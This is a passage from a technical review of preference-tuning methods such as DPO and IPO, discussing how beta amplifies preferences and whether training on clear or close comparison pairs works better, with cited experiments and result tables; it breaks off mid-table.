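Close comparisons are the most vulnerable to limited data, because a small error in the estimated gap can reverse the order. Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items with known true scores. They then spaced the scores evenly, which kept the order but widened the narrowest gaps. Networks ranked the evenly spaced items much more accurately when data were scarce, and the advantage shrank as data grew.

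If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, more data reduces the error but can't eliminate it. In another simulation, when the model was right, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When the researchers altered the preferences so that no set of scores could reproduce them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though training had found the scores that came closest. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong in this way when the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one. Meta's editing step for Llama 3 produces such pairs.

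### How β multiplies a preference

Even when the preference probabilities are known exactly, training doesn't produce a language model that reproduces them. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B in the formula for π* cancels Z(x) and shows that training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(reward gap/β).

With β at 1, the factor is 19 for the 95/5 preference and 1.22 for the 55/45 preference. A model that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing A 95% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, as often as judges prefer it. With β at 0.1, the 55/45 preference multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the model writes A 88% of the time. The table gives the factors for the four values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried in an experiment on generating positive film reviews. The shares assume an even start and count only A and B.

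| β | 55/45 preference: odds multiplied by | Share of A | 95/5 preference: odds multiplied by | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 | 51% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 55% | 19 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | about 6 trillion | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | about 4 × 10²⁵ | almost 100% |

At low β, a weak preference can therefore turn into a firm habit even when the labels contain no errors. The objective is designed to reward the model for writing the better response, not for matching how judges split. Any particular text is a very unlikely output, so a change in the odds between two texts hardly matters by itself. It matters when the texts differ in a general feature, such as whether they end with a closing remark or compliment the user, because the same shift can then appear across many answers.

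These figures describe the end point of the optimisation, and real training usually stops well before that point. They also describe only which response the model writes. The report later addresses the separate, empirical question of whether the model expresses too much confidence.

### When a preference looks certain

The best-known criticism of DPO concerns preferences that appear unanimous. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a response that beats another every time. The Bradley-Terry model can give a probability of exactly 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. An infinite gap makes exp(gap/β) infinite, and therefore the odds too, whatever β is. The best model then never writes the losing response, however strongly β was meant to keep it close to the starting model.

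Few preferences are certain, but small samples make many of them look that way. Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily appear as 100% when there are only a few labels. With one label per pair, every preference appears certain, even a 55/45 one. Three independent judges would all agree on a 55/45 pair about 26% of the time, and in about a third of those cases they would choose the less popular response.

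A lone label has no opposing label to balance its weight w. This weight shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the loss can always fall a little further.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the use of log-odds. Moving a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, and so does moving it from 0.99 to 0.9918. The objective rewards both improvements equally, although hardly anyone would notice the second. Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is less exposed to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the enormous scores needed to fit unanimous labels. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

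Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. In practice this gives a squared loss:

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the change since the start of training in the logarithm of the odds of y⁺ against y⁻. (Azar and colleagues write τ for β.) Each label now has a finite target. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. If a pair has labels in both directions, the model settles on their average. The next table compares the end points of the two methods for A and B at that β.

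| Labels on the pair | DPO multiplies the odds by | IPO multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 55 for A, 45 for B | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 95 for A, 5 for B | about 6 trillion | 90 |
| One label, for A | no limit | 148 |

IPO clearly fixes the problem it was built for, and people still choose it for that reason. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) favours IPO because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL penalty.

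But IPO doesn't recover preference strength from single labels. It gives every single-label pair the same target, which *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) identifies as a weakness because the target is too high for close pairs and too low for clear ones. The target is right only at a true reward gap of 0.5, or a preference of about 62%. A 55/45 pair with one label gets a factor of 148, although its true reward gap would justify only 7.4. Correcting this requires outside information about preference strength, which margin terms and soft labels supply.

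IPO's fixed target may also be too small to overcome the starting model's tendency to favour a rejected response, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). If the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, raising the chosen response's relative likelihood by a factor of 148 still leaves the rejected response almost seven times as likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both could become much less likely while the ratio stays on target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the result also depends on which responses the developer samples for comparison, because IPO in effect scores a response by its average win rate against them.

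The evidence in the original paper is also slight, since Azar and colleagues tested both methods on toy problems with three or four possible actions and left language models to future work. In one test with three actions, the data contained one comparison for each pair, and one action won both of its comparisons. DPO learned to choose that action every time, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed close to its starting point when β was large.

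Unlike this toy, which has a separate adjustable number for each action and so can fit every label perfectly, a language model uses the same parameters for every pair. This probably matters, because pushing one close comparison to an extreme tends to worsen the model's fit on similar pairs with the opposite label. I expect the runaway gaps to appear mainly on clear comparisons, where the labels agree, unless training repeats the data so often that the model memorises individual pairs.

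### How one strong preference moves another

Strong preferences also affect pairs that nobody compared. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B equal those of A over C plus those of C over B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines what this implies when some preference probabilities are near 0 or 1.

In any model that computes preferences from score differences through a smooth, symmetric, increasing function, the probability of A over B can provably change arbitrarily many times as fast as the probability of A over C. This happens as the preference between A and C approaches certainty while the preference between C and B nearly offsets it.

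An error in a strong preference changes a model's other predictions more than the same error in a weak one. Suppose A and B are about evenly matched. If the preference for A over C is 55%, an error of one percentage point in it moves the predicted preference for A over B by about one point. At 95% the same error moves the prediction by about five points, and at 99% by about 25.

Xu and Kankanhalli's own example has two reward models trained on the same data, in which A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Through chance differences in training, one model learns 0.9999 for A over C and the other learns 0.9801. They report that the prediction for A over B then moves from 0.96 to 0.50. (Their formula actually gives 0.995 for the first model, so the swing is a little larger.)

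The small shift from 0.9999 to 0.9801 cuts the odds from 9,999:1 to 49:1, but a dataset rarely contains enough labels to distinguish the two. Even if the true figure were 0.9801, fifty independent judges would all agree 37% of the time. Chance and training settings then largely determine the size of the gap, and the error carries over into every prediction that depends on it.

Some reward models produce such extreme preferences much more often than others. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two reward models on the same 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the chosen response a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of pairs, while a smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 2%. Sorting pairs by reward gap would therefore yield very different numbers of clear comparisons depending on the model.

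Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether the effect carries over to a language model. They wrote synthetic data about dogs, cats and birds, in which each prompt asks which of two animals the model prefers and the two responses name different ones. In one version, 99% of the pairs comparing dogs with birds favour dogs, and the share of pairs favouring birds over cats varies from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. No pair compares dogs with cats. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset using DPO with β at 0.1, repeated this for every ordering of the animals and with three random seeds, and asked each trained model for its preference 200 times.

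Small changes in the data sometimes moved the learned preferences from near 0 to near 1, including preferences between animals that the data never compared. Zephyr-7B-alpha, another language model, behaved similarly. The effect was weaker when the researchers replaced the 99% preference with an even split.

The results fit the theorem only in part. By the formula, a model should prefer dogs to cats 84% of the time when 5% of pairs favour birds over cats, so the jump should come at the bottom of the range. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some large changes came elsewhere, and suggest the model's existing biases or difficulties in optimisation as the cause. Another possible explanation is the choice of β. With β at 0.1, moving the data from 45% to 55% in favour of birds raises the best model's preference for birds from 12% to 88%, and this sharp jump does not depend on a third animal.

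The setting also differs greatly from ordinary preference tuning. It has three options, one-sentence answers and many labels on the same few comparisons, whereas a real dataset has thousands of prompts and usually one label for each pair of long responses. The theorem applies directly to reward models because they assign scores. For language models, the experiment makes it plausible that strong preferences affect untested comparisons, but it can't show how often this happens or whether it makes answers worse.

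Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers face a trade-off between representing dominant preferences faithfully and keeping the model robust. They suggest that accepting lower robustness may suit a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while weakening dominant preferences may suit a general-purpose model. Their experiment doesn't measure how much weakening them would reduce the quality of the answers.

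## The case for training on clear comparisons

The label on a close comparison is nearly random, yet it starts training with the same weight as the label on a clear one. People who favour clear comparisons therefore argue that developers should leave out the close ones. They expect a small set of clear pairs to train a better model than the full dataset would, at a fraction of the cost. Meta's decision to train Llama 3 only on pairs graded "better" or "significantly better" fits this view. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) write that "models benefit when the underlying preferences in the data are explicit and well-defined".

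### Which pairs in HH-RLHF do harm

HH-RLHF doesn't record how strong each preference is, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, estimated strength from the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the ten gaps for each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label. In a dataset of summaries from OpenAI, the share was about 15%.

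In one pair with a negative gap (−5.86), a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. In a pair with a gap very close to zero, the two responses are similar questions about what kind of running plan the user wants. In a pair with a gap of 9.16, the annotator preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address to a response that included it.

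To check these estimates, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which they had kept out of training, and sorted them by gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest gaps.

They then sorted the training set the same way and trained a new reward model on each tenth of it. Models trained on either of the bottom two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next two tenths learned almost nothing, scoring about 50%, so only the top 60% of the data was useful.

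This is good evidence that much of HH-RLHF is unhelpful, but a gap of −5.86 looks more like a clear comparison with the wrong label than a close comparison, and the harmful pairs are mostly of this kind. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the bottom fifth, models trained on those pairs did about as well as models trained on ordinary pairs, which wouldn't happen if the labels were random. The close comparisons are in the next fifth. Models trained only on that fifth learned little, but their accuracy didn't fall below chance. Removing or correcting the mislabelled pairs might therefore bring most of the benefit.

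The sorting also makes the bottom fifth likely to produce a poor result. The ten models learned whatever most of the labels have in common, so a pair with a negative gap is one whose label goes against the majority. A model trained only on such pairs will do badly on validation labels that mostly follow the majority, whether the annotators made mistakes or had unusual tastes. GPT-4's labels are a partly independent check, though they may well reflect the majority's tastes too.

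Wang and colleagues kept all their data. In one version of their method, they flipped the labels on the comparisons with the lowest gaps, trained a reward model and used it for RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model's responses with those of a model trained with standard RLHF. The new model won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on 100 harmful prompts, but won 20 and lost 20 on 100 ordinary requests for help. The researchers suggest that the labels on harmful prompts were especially noisy. They also tried using the average gap as a soft label or a margin term, both of which record preference strength instead of using it to select data.

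### Small subsets against full datasets

Deng and colleagues give a theoretical reason for selecting pairs. Suppose each label depends on the true difference in reward plus a random error. Errors make preferences look more evenly split than they are, so the model learns reward differences that are too small. For example, if judges truly prefer A 95% of the time but 10% of labels are flipped at random, A wins only 86% of the labels, and the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.82.

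Selecting pairs with large measured gaps makes the learned gaps larger, because these pairs have fewer wrong labels and their errors tend to exaggerate the true difference. Deng and colleagues argue that this can offset the shrinkage. But the two effects need not be equal, and strict selection could make the learned gaps too large. The researchers call regularisation or early stopping indispensable when the selected pairs are perfectly separable, because the learned gaps can then grow without limit.

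The BeeS selection method uses two measures of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. One comes from a public reward model, and the other is the implicit reward gap of a small language model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The two measures correlate only weakly. BeeS converts each gap into a probability that the label is right and combines them as p₁p₂/(p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)). Two probabilities of 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair needs support from both measures to rank highly.

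The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs chosen in various ways, and GPT-4 judged the results. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Largest gap, reward model | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest gap, implicit reward | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Gap near zero, reward model | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
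| Gap near zero, implicit reward | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative gap, reward model | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Most negative gap, implicit reward | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Random 2,000 pairs | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

BeeS beat the full dataset by a wide margin on summaries and UltraFeedback and came slightly behind it on HH-RLHF. Training on pairs with a gap near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons, as the view predicts, but only by 3 to 10 points. Training on pairs with the most negative gaps, whose labels appear to be reversed, gave results 14.5 to 57 points worse than random pairs. As in Wang and colleagues' results, these pairs did far more damage than close comparisons.

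The table also shows that, on summaries, training on the pairs with the largest implicit gaps produced a worse model than training on random pairs, so a pair that looks clear by one measure can still be a bad one to train on. Training on 2,000 random pairs also gave better results than training on the full dataset on two of the three tasks, so some of the advantage of a small clear subset may come from its being small.

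Deng and colleagues also ran a larger test on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs that BeeS selected from each of two datasets, about 10% of the data. In all four cases, these models scored higher than models trained on the full dataset, by 3.6 to 4.0 points. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the lead was 1.4 to 4.1 points. With a stronger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the corrected lead was only 0.2 points.

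One of the rival methods in this test selected pairs whose responses were similar, as measured by semantic overlap. On the length-corrected score, training on these pairs beat training on random pairs in three of the four cases and beat training on the full dataset in one. This is evidence against the claim that close pairs are mostly noise, although similar responses can still differ in quality.

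Another method takes less compute because it needs no reward model. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) computed how likely the starting model was to write each response, per token, and kept the pairs in which the two figures differed most, regardless of which response the model favoured. On UltraFeedback, pairs with a larger difference also had GPT-4 quality scores that were further apart.

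The gains were modest. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions, one Llama model scored 7.80 after training on 31% of the pairs and 7.40 after training on all of them. Another scored 7.88 with 57% of the pairs and 7.74 with all of them. Mistral 7B did best with 70% of the data (7.13, against 6.96 for the full set) and gained almost nothing from stricter selection. Diwan and colleagues compared their subsets only with the full dataset, not with random subsets of the same size, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from clear pairs and how much from less training.

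### How wide the gap should be

If clear pairs are better than close ones, the clearest pairs might be best. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical argument for this, based on how quickly DPO converges. It derives an upper limit on the size of the gradient after a given number of steps. Part of that limit is proportional to 1 + γc, where γ is the share of pairs with a large gap in both true reward and the model's own implicit reward, and c is a number between −1 and 0. A larger γ lowers the limit, so training should settle sooner.

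Su and colleagues then sample these pairs more often, by a factor μ, which changes the expression to 1 + μγc. The printed theorem restricts μ to between 0 and 1, which would make the pairs rarer and raise the limit, but their conclusion requires μ to be greater than 1. With that correction the argument holds, though it concerns the speed of training, not the quality of the final model. Training may settle quickly simply because the model has little left to learn from pairs it already separates widely.

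Experiments suggest that the most extreme pairs aren't the best to train on. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had four language models each write 200 responses to every prompt, and scored the responses with a reward model. They picked seven responses per prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score μ and to one and two standard deviations (σ) either side of it. These make 21 possible pairs, so they trained 84 models by DPO, one for each combination of pair type and starting model.

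The usual practice is to pair the best response with the worst, but pairing a response at μ + 2σ with one at μ − 2σ worked better in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 48.2% with the μ ± 2σ pairs and 43.1% with the best-and-worst pairs. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on this model with 400 responses per prompt.

| Rejected response | Win rate when the best response is chosen | Win rate when μ + 2σ is chosen |
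|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | not tested |

Pairs with narrow gaps clearly did worst. Label noise can't be the whole reason, because the reward model that supplied the labels always ranked the responses by its own scores. A narrow gap may leave the model with little to learn from. No type of pair made any model worse than it was before training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8%, and even pairing the best response with one at μ + 2σ improved it a little.

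Once the gap between the chosen and rejected responses was moderately wide, its exact size hardly mattered, except when the rejected response was the worst one. When the best response was chosen, rejecting an average response worked almost as well as rejecting one two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ). Performance dropped sharply when the worst response was rejected, which worked no better than rejecting one at μ + σ.

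Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best results. They argue that a pair provides almost no further training signal when its two reward scores are very far apart. That explanation doesn't quite fit DPO, which weights pairs by the model's implicit rewards rather than the reward model's scores. A simpler possibility is that the worst of several hundred responses is usually an anomaly, such as garbled or truncated text, so learning to avoid it wouldn't help with the mistakes the model normally makes.

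Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in HH-RLHF, where the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences didn't train the best reward model. Training loss fell faster on that tenth than on any other while validation loss rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Softening the labels on that tenth reduced the overfitting. The gaps that their ten reward models assigned also varied most for pairs at the two extremes, so an individual model's ranking of the clearest pairs is unreliable.

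### Delta learning

Delta learning has a stronger model write every chosen response and a weaker model write every rejected one, instead of using scores to pick them. Geng and colleagues propose that the difference between these responses can improve a model that is already at least as good as the stronger one.

They first tested this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 of them per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average barely moved. One extra heading is a slight difference, and many judges would call such a pair close, but it had a huge effect because the preferred answer had the extra heading in every pair.

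For a realistic test, the researchers used the prompts from Tülu 3, an open training recipe in which GPT-4o picks the best responses from a pool of models, some with over 70 billion parameters. They instead had Qwen 2.5 3B write the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original data, whose GPT-4o annotation alone cost about $10,000, raised it to 63.0.

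Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected responses until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off, so a moderate gap was again enough. Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones came from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. Training on these pairings lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that this does most harm when both responses are much better than what the model can write itself, because it then learns to avoid good answers.

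Labels based on model size matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs. Yet when the researchers replaced them with GPT-4o's labels, the average score was 62.9, slightly lower than before. If wrong labels were the main thing holding models back, relabelling a fifth of the data should have helped. (Many of the disputed pairs may have been close, in which case their labels mattered little.)

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate when its angle to the correct direction is smaller. Training moves the student classifier along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. This difference points partly towards the correct direction whenever the stronger teacher's angle is smaller than the weaker teacher's, even if both teachers are poor. The rest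 of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to the student's own errors and so rarely reinforce them.

The useful part of each step is proportional to (a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²), where a₀ is the student's cosine. The second factor is 0.75 when a₀ is 0.5 but only 0.19 when a₀ is 0.9, so the same gap between a₁ and a₂ improves a strong student less. Training for too long also does harm, because the student eventually fits the teachers' errors.

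The *Olmo 3* team used delta learning at scale. They first tried to update an older preference recipe by having better models write the responses, but this brought no improvement. Pairs judged by GPT outperformed the older data once the team widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses. The final mix combined these pairs with delta learning pairs because the two kinds improved different skills. The best amount of preference data also varied by task.

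*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that delta learning also works for reasoning. The same 3-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected solution, while increasingly capable models wrote the chosen ones. Performance on mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, but performance on science and coding rose steadily. A judge also rated individual pairs on qualities such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences matched or beat training on all 16,500.

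In another experiment, Lee and colleagues built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, pairing right and wrong answers in every combination. Mathematics accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with all four, including the one where the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Gains of this size therefore don't show that a model has learned the preference its developers intended.

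### When a large capability gap doesn't help

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a case in which training on pairs of responses, one from a 7-billion-parameter search model and one from its 3-billion-parameter sibling, did not improve a stronger student model. Only about a fifth of the reasoning pairs had exactly one correct response, and in most of the rest both were wrong. When only one response was correct, it came from the larger model about two-thirds of the time.

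Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a more general problem. They took an existing preference dataset, with responses from many models and labels from an AI judge, and made new versions in which a single pair of models rewrote all the responses. Training on the original data raised a small OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models also improved when trained on the original data. When trained on responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three of them got worse and the rest stayed level or gained much less.

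Their explanation is that each model has habits of style, which become clues to the label when one model always writes the chosen response. In Olmo 3's unfiltered delta learning data, for instance, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer in about a fifth of pairs. If the stronger model uses bullet points in a share p of its responses and the weaker one in a share q, bullet points alone predict the label with accuracy ½ + ½|p − q|. With shares of 80% and 20%, the accuracy is 80%. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the same clue appears throughout. The trained model can reduce the loss by copying such habits instead of learning what makes a response good.

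Curci and colleagues recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained by using more models to write the responses, still without a judge. Their results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the OLMo 2 preference data with a single pair of Qwen models. The two teams used different students, prompts and generators, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Blank and colleagues link delta learning data to sycophancy, so style may not be the only habit that transfers.

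### What the studies measured

All of these studies define a clear comparison by a model's scores or by the capability gap, rather than by agreement among human annotators. The next section covers an experiment in which Gooding and Mansoor selected pairs by annotator agreement.

The studies also provide little evidence about overconfidence, sycophancy or bland hedging. The main results for BeeS, the 84 models and the reference-model method are win rates or grades from an AI judge. Such a judge may rate an answer higher because it is more accurate, sounds more certain or agrees with the user, and these results don't distinguish between those reasons.

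The delta learning studies rely more on benchmarks with known answers, though Xiao and colleagues also ran a few. Their method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 36.0 to 39.7. Training on ordinary pairs of the best and worst of five responses raised it to 40.6. A model with a higher score gives fewer false answers, but it can still be far too sure of the ones that remain.

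## The case for keeping close comparisons

Clear comparisons teach a model to avoid answers that almost nobody would defend, but a capable model rarely writes such answers. It usually chooses between two decent responses, one of which is slightly more relevant, better in tone or more careful with the facts. People who want to keep close comparisons argue that models learn these finer qualities from hard choices. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning, where the crucial distinctions are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses.

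Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare preference data to fruit on a tree. Grammatical errors hang lowest, because anyone can label them with confidence. Tone and conciseness are higher up, and factual correctness is near the top. They warn that seeking maximum agreement produces "comparisons containing superficial learning opportunities", and suggest that developers generate and label the easy pairs automatically so that annotators can work on the hard ones.

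*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a mathematical reason to care about choices between good responses. RLHF ideally scales the probability of each response in proportion to exp(reward/β), so the highest-scoring responses dominate. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best tenth of the starting model's responses make up 63% of what the ideal trained model writes, and the worst half make up less than 1%. A reward model's mistakes in ranking the best responses therefore damage most of the output, while mistakes among the bad ones are almost harmless.

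The researchers tested this with rubrics (lists of grading criteria), which GPT-4.1 refined by noting what distinguished two responses. Training with rubrics refined on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a better model than training with rubrics refined on pairs from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with win rates of 42.2% against 39.1% on finance questions and 26.5% against 22.4% on health questions. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the experiment varied the quality of the responses rather than how close they were to each other in quality.

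### Four sets of summaries

Gooding and Mansoor ran the most direct test, because they measured closeness by how people voted. They used OpenAI's dataset of 64,832 judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

The researchers drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs from those that several annotators had judged. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a spread of agreement similar to the original dataset's, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the set with the spread of agreement was the most accurate and improved fastest. The one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

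They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of summaries of news articles. The experts rated coherence (how well organised a summary is), consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency (the quality of its sentences) and relevance (whether it picks out the important content). The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A value of 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

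| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The set with a spread of agreement levels scored best on coherence and relevance, as people who want to keep close comparisons would expect. But it scored much worse than the highest-agreement set on consistency, which measures factual accuracy and is supposed to be one of the harder qualities to learn. Perhaps most annotators reject a summary that misstates its source, so factual errors mostly produce clear comparisons.

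Even these differences may be partly chance. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the spread, yet the two differ by 0.34 on consistency, which is more than the spread and the highest-agreement set differ on any of the other three qualities. If two similar samples can differ by so much, the table is weak evidence of which qualities a model learns from close pairs.

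Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train a small language model to write summaries. They scored the results with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. The spread again gave the highest scores before overfitting began, and the lowest-agreement set gave the lowest. The highest-agreement set did not improve two of the three ROUGE scores, even though its reward model had done well on the earlier tests.

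However, ROUGE measures the qualities at issue poorly. In the same comparison with expert ratings, one version of ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.07 with coherence and 0.24 with relevance. The study also covers a single task, uses small training sets, and tests on a random sample of pairs, which favours training sets with a similar mix. Its firmest result is that close comparisons alone make bad training data, since the lowest-agreement set came last on every measure above. The evidence for keeping some close pairs alongside clear ones is weaker.

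### Pairs that a model finds hard

Most later studies use a model's scores instead of votes to identify close pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) took a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO and computed its implicit reward gap for every pair in four datasets. They then trained other models on the tenth of each dataset with the lowest gaps.

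With DPO, models trained on these pairs beat those trained on a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length. They matched or beat models trained on the full dataset in every case. Reward models trained on these pairs beat those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets, but beat those trained on the full data on only one. The gains were often largest on a section of harder conversational comparisons. With the Skywork dataset, for example, accuracy on that section was 77.9% with the selected tenth, 64.3% with a random tenth and 68.9% with all the data. One would expect this if hard pairs teach finer distinctions.

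The theory behind the method is less convincing. Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with a gap near zero have larger gradients than pairs the model already separates. But every pair starts DPO with the same weight, regardless of the gap another model gives it. They also argue that an even split is the most informative because it has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

A label can be hard to predict without being informative. If either response is equally likely, before anyone votes, to be the more popular one, a single label gives about 0.71 bits of information about which one is more popular when the true preference is 95/5. When the preference is 55/45, the label gives 0.007 bits, about a hundredth as much.

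The method also ranks gaps by their signed value, so it first picks the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the model's ranking contradicts the label. Deng and colleagues got very poor results from training on such pairs. The two teams used very different models to measure the gap, which may explain the conflict, but the results are hard to read as evidence about close comparisons in particular.

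In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that hard pairs do harm but that larger models can use more of them. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured the loss on each pair in the other half, counting a pair as hard if its loss was high. Leaving out the hardest pairs improved all four of the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models they tested. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. A filter tuned on a small model may therefore throw away pairs that a larger one could learn from.

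Gao and colleagues also flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, and they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main problem. The result makes it unlikely that most of those labels were backwards, but they could still have been noisy, because random labels are still random after flipping.

### Imitating the chosen response

DPO may be the wrong way to train on close pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. They suspect this happens when the two responses are so similar that the training signal becomes unstable. SFT avoids the problem because it only raises the probability of the chosen response.

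Their method sorts UltraFeedback by the difference between the two responses' ratings. It applies DPO to the pairs in order, from the widest difference to the narrowest, but stops before the 7,387 pairs that differ by less than half a point. For those, about 12% of the data, it switches to SFT on the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. (The method is called MixDPO. *MixDPO* (2026) is a different paper, whose method replaces DPO's single β with a distribution of values learned from the data.)

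| Model and test | DPO | DPO, then SFT on close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 9.4% | 14.4% |
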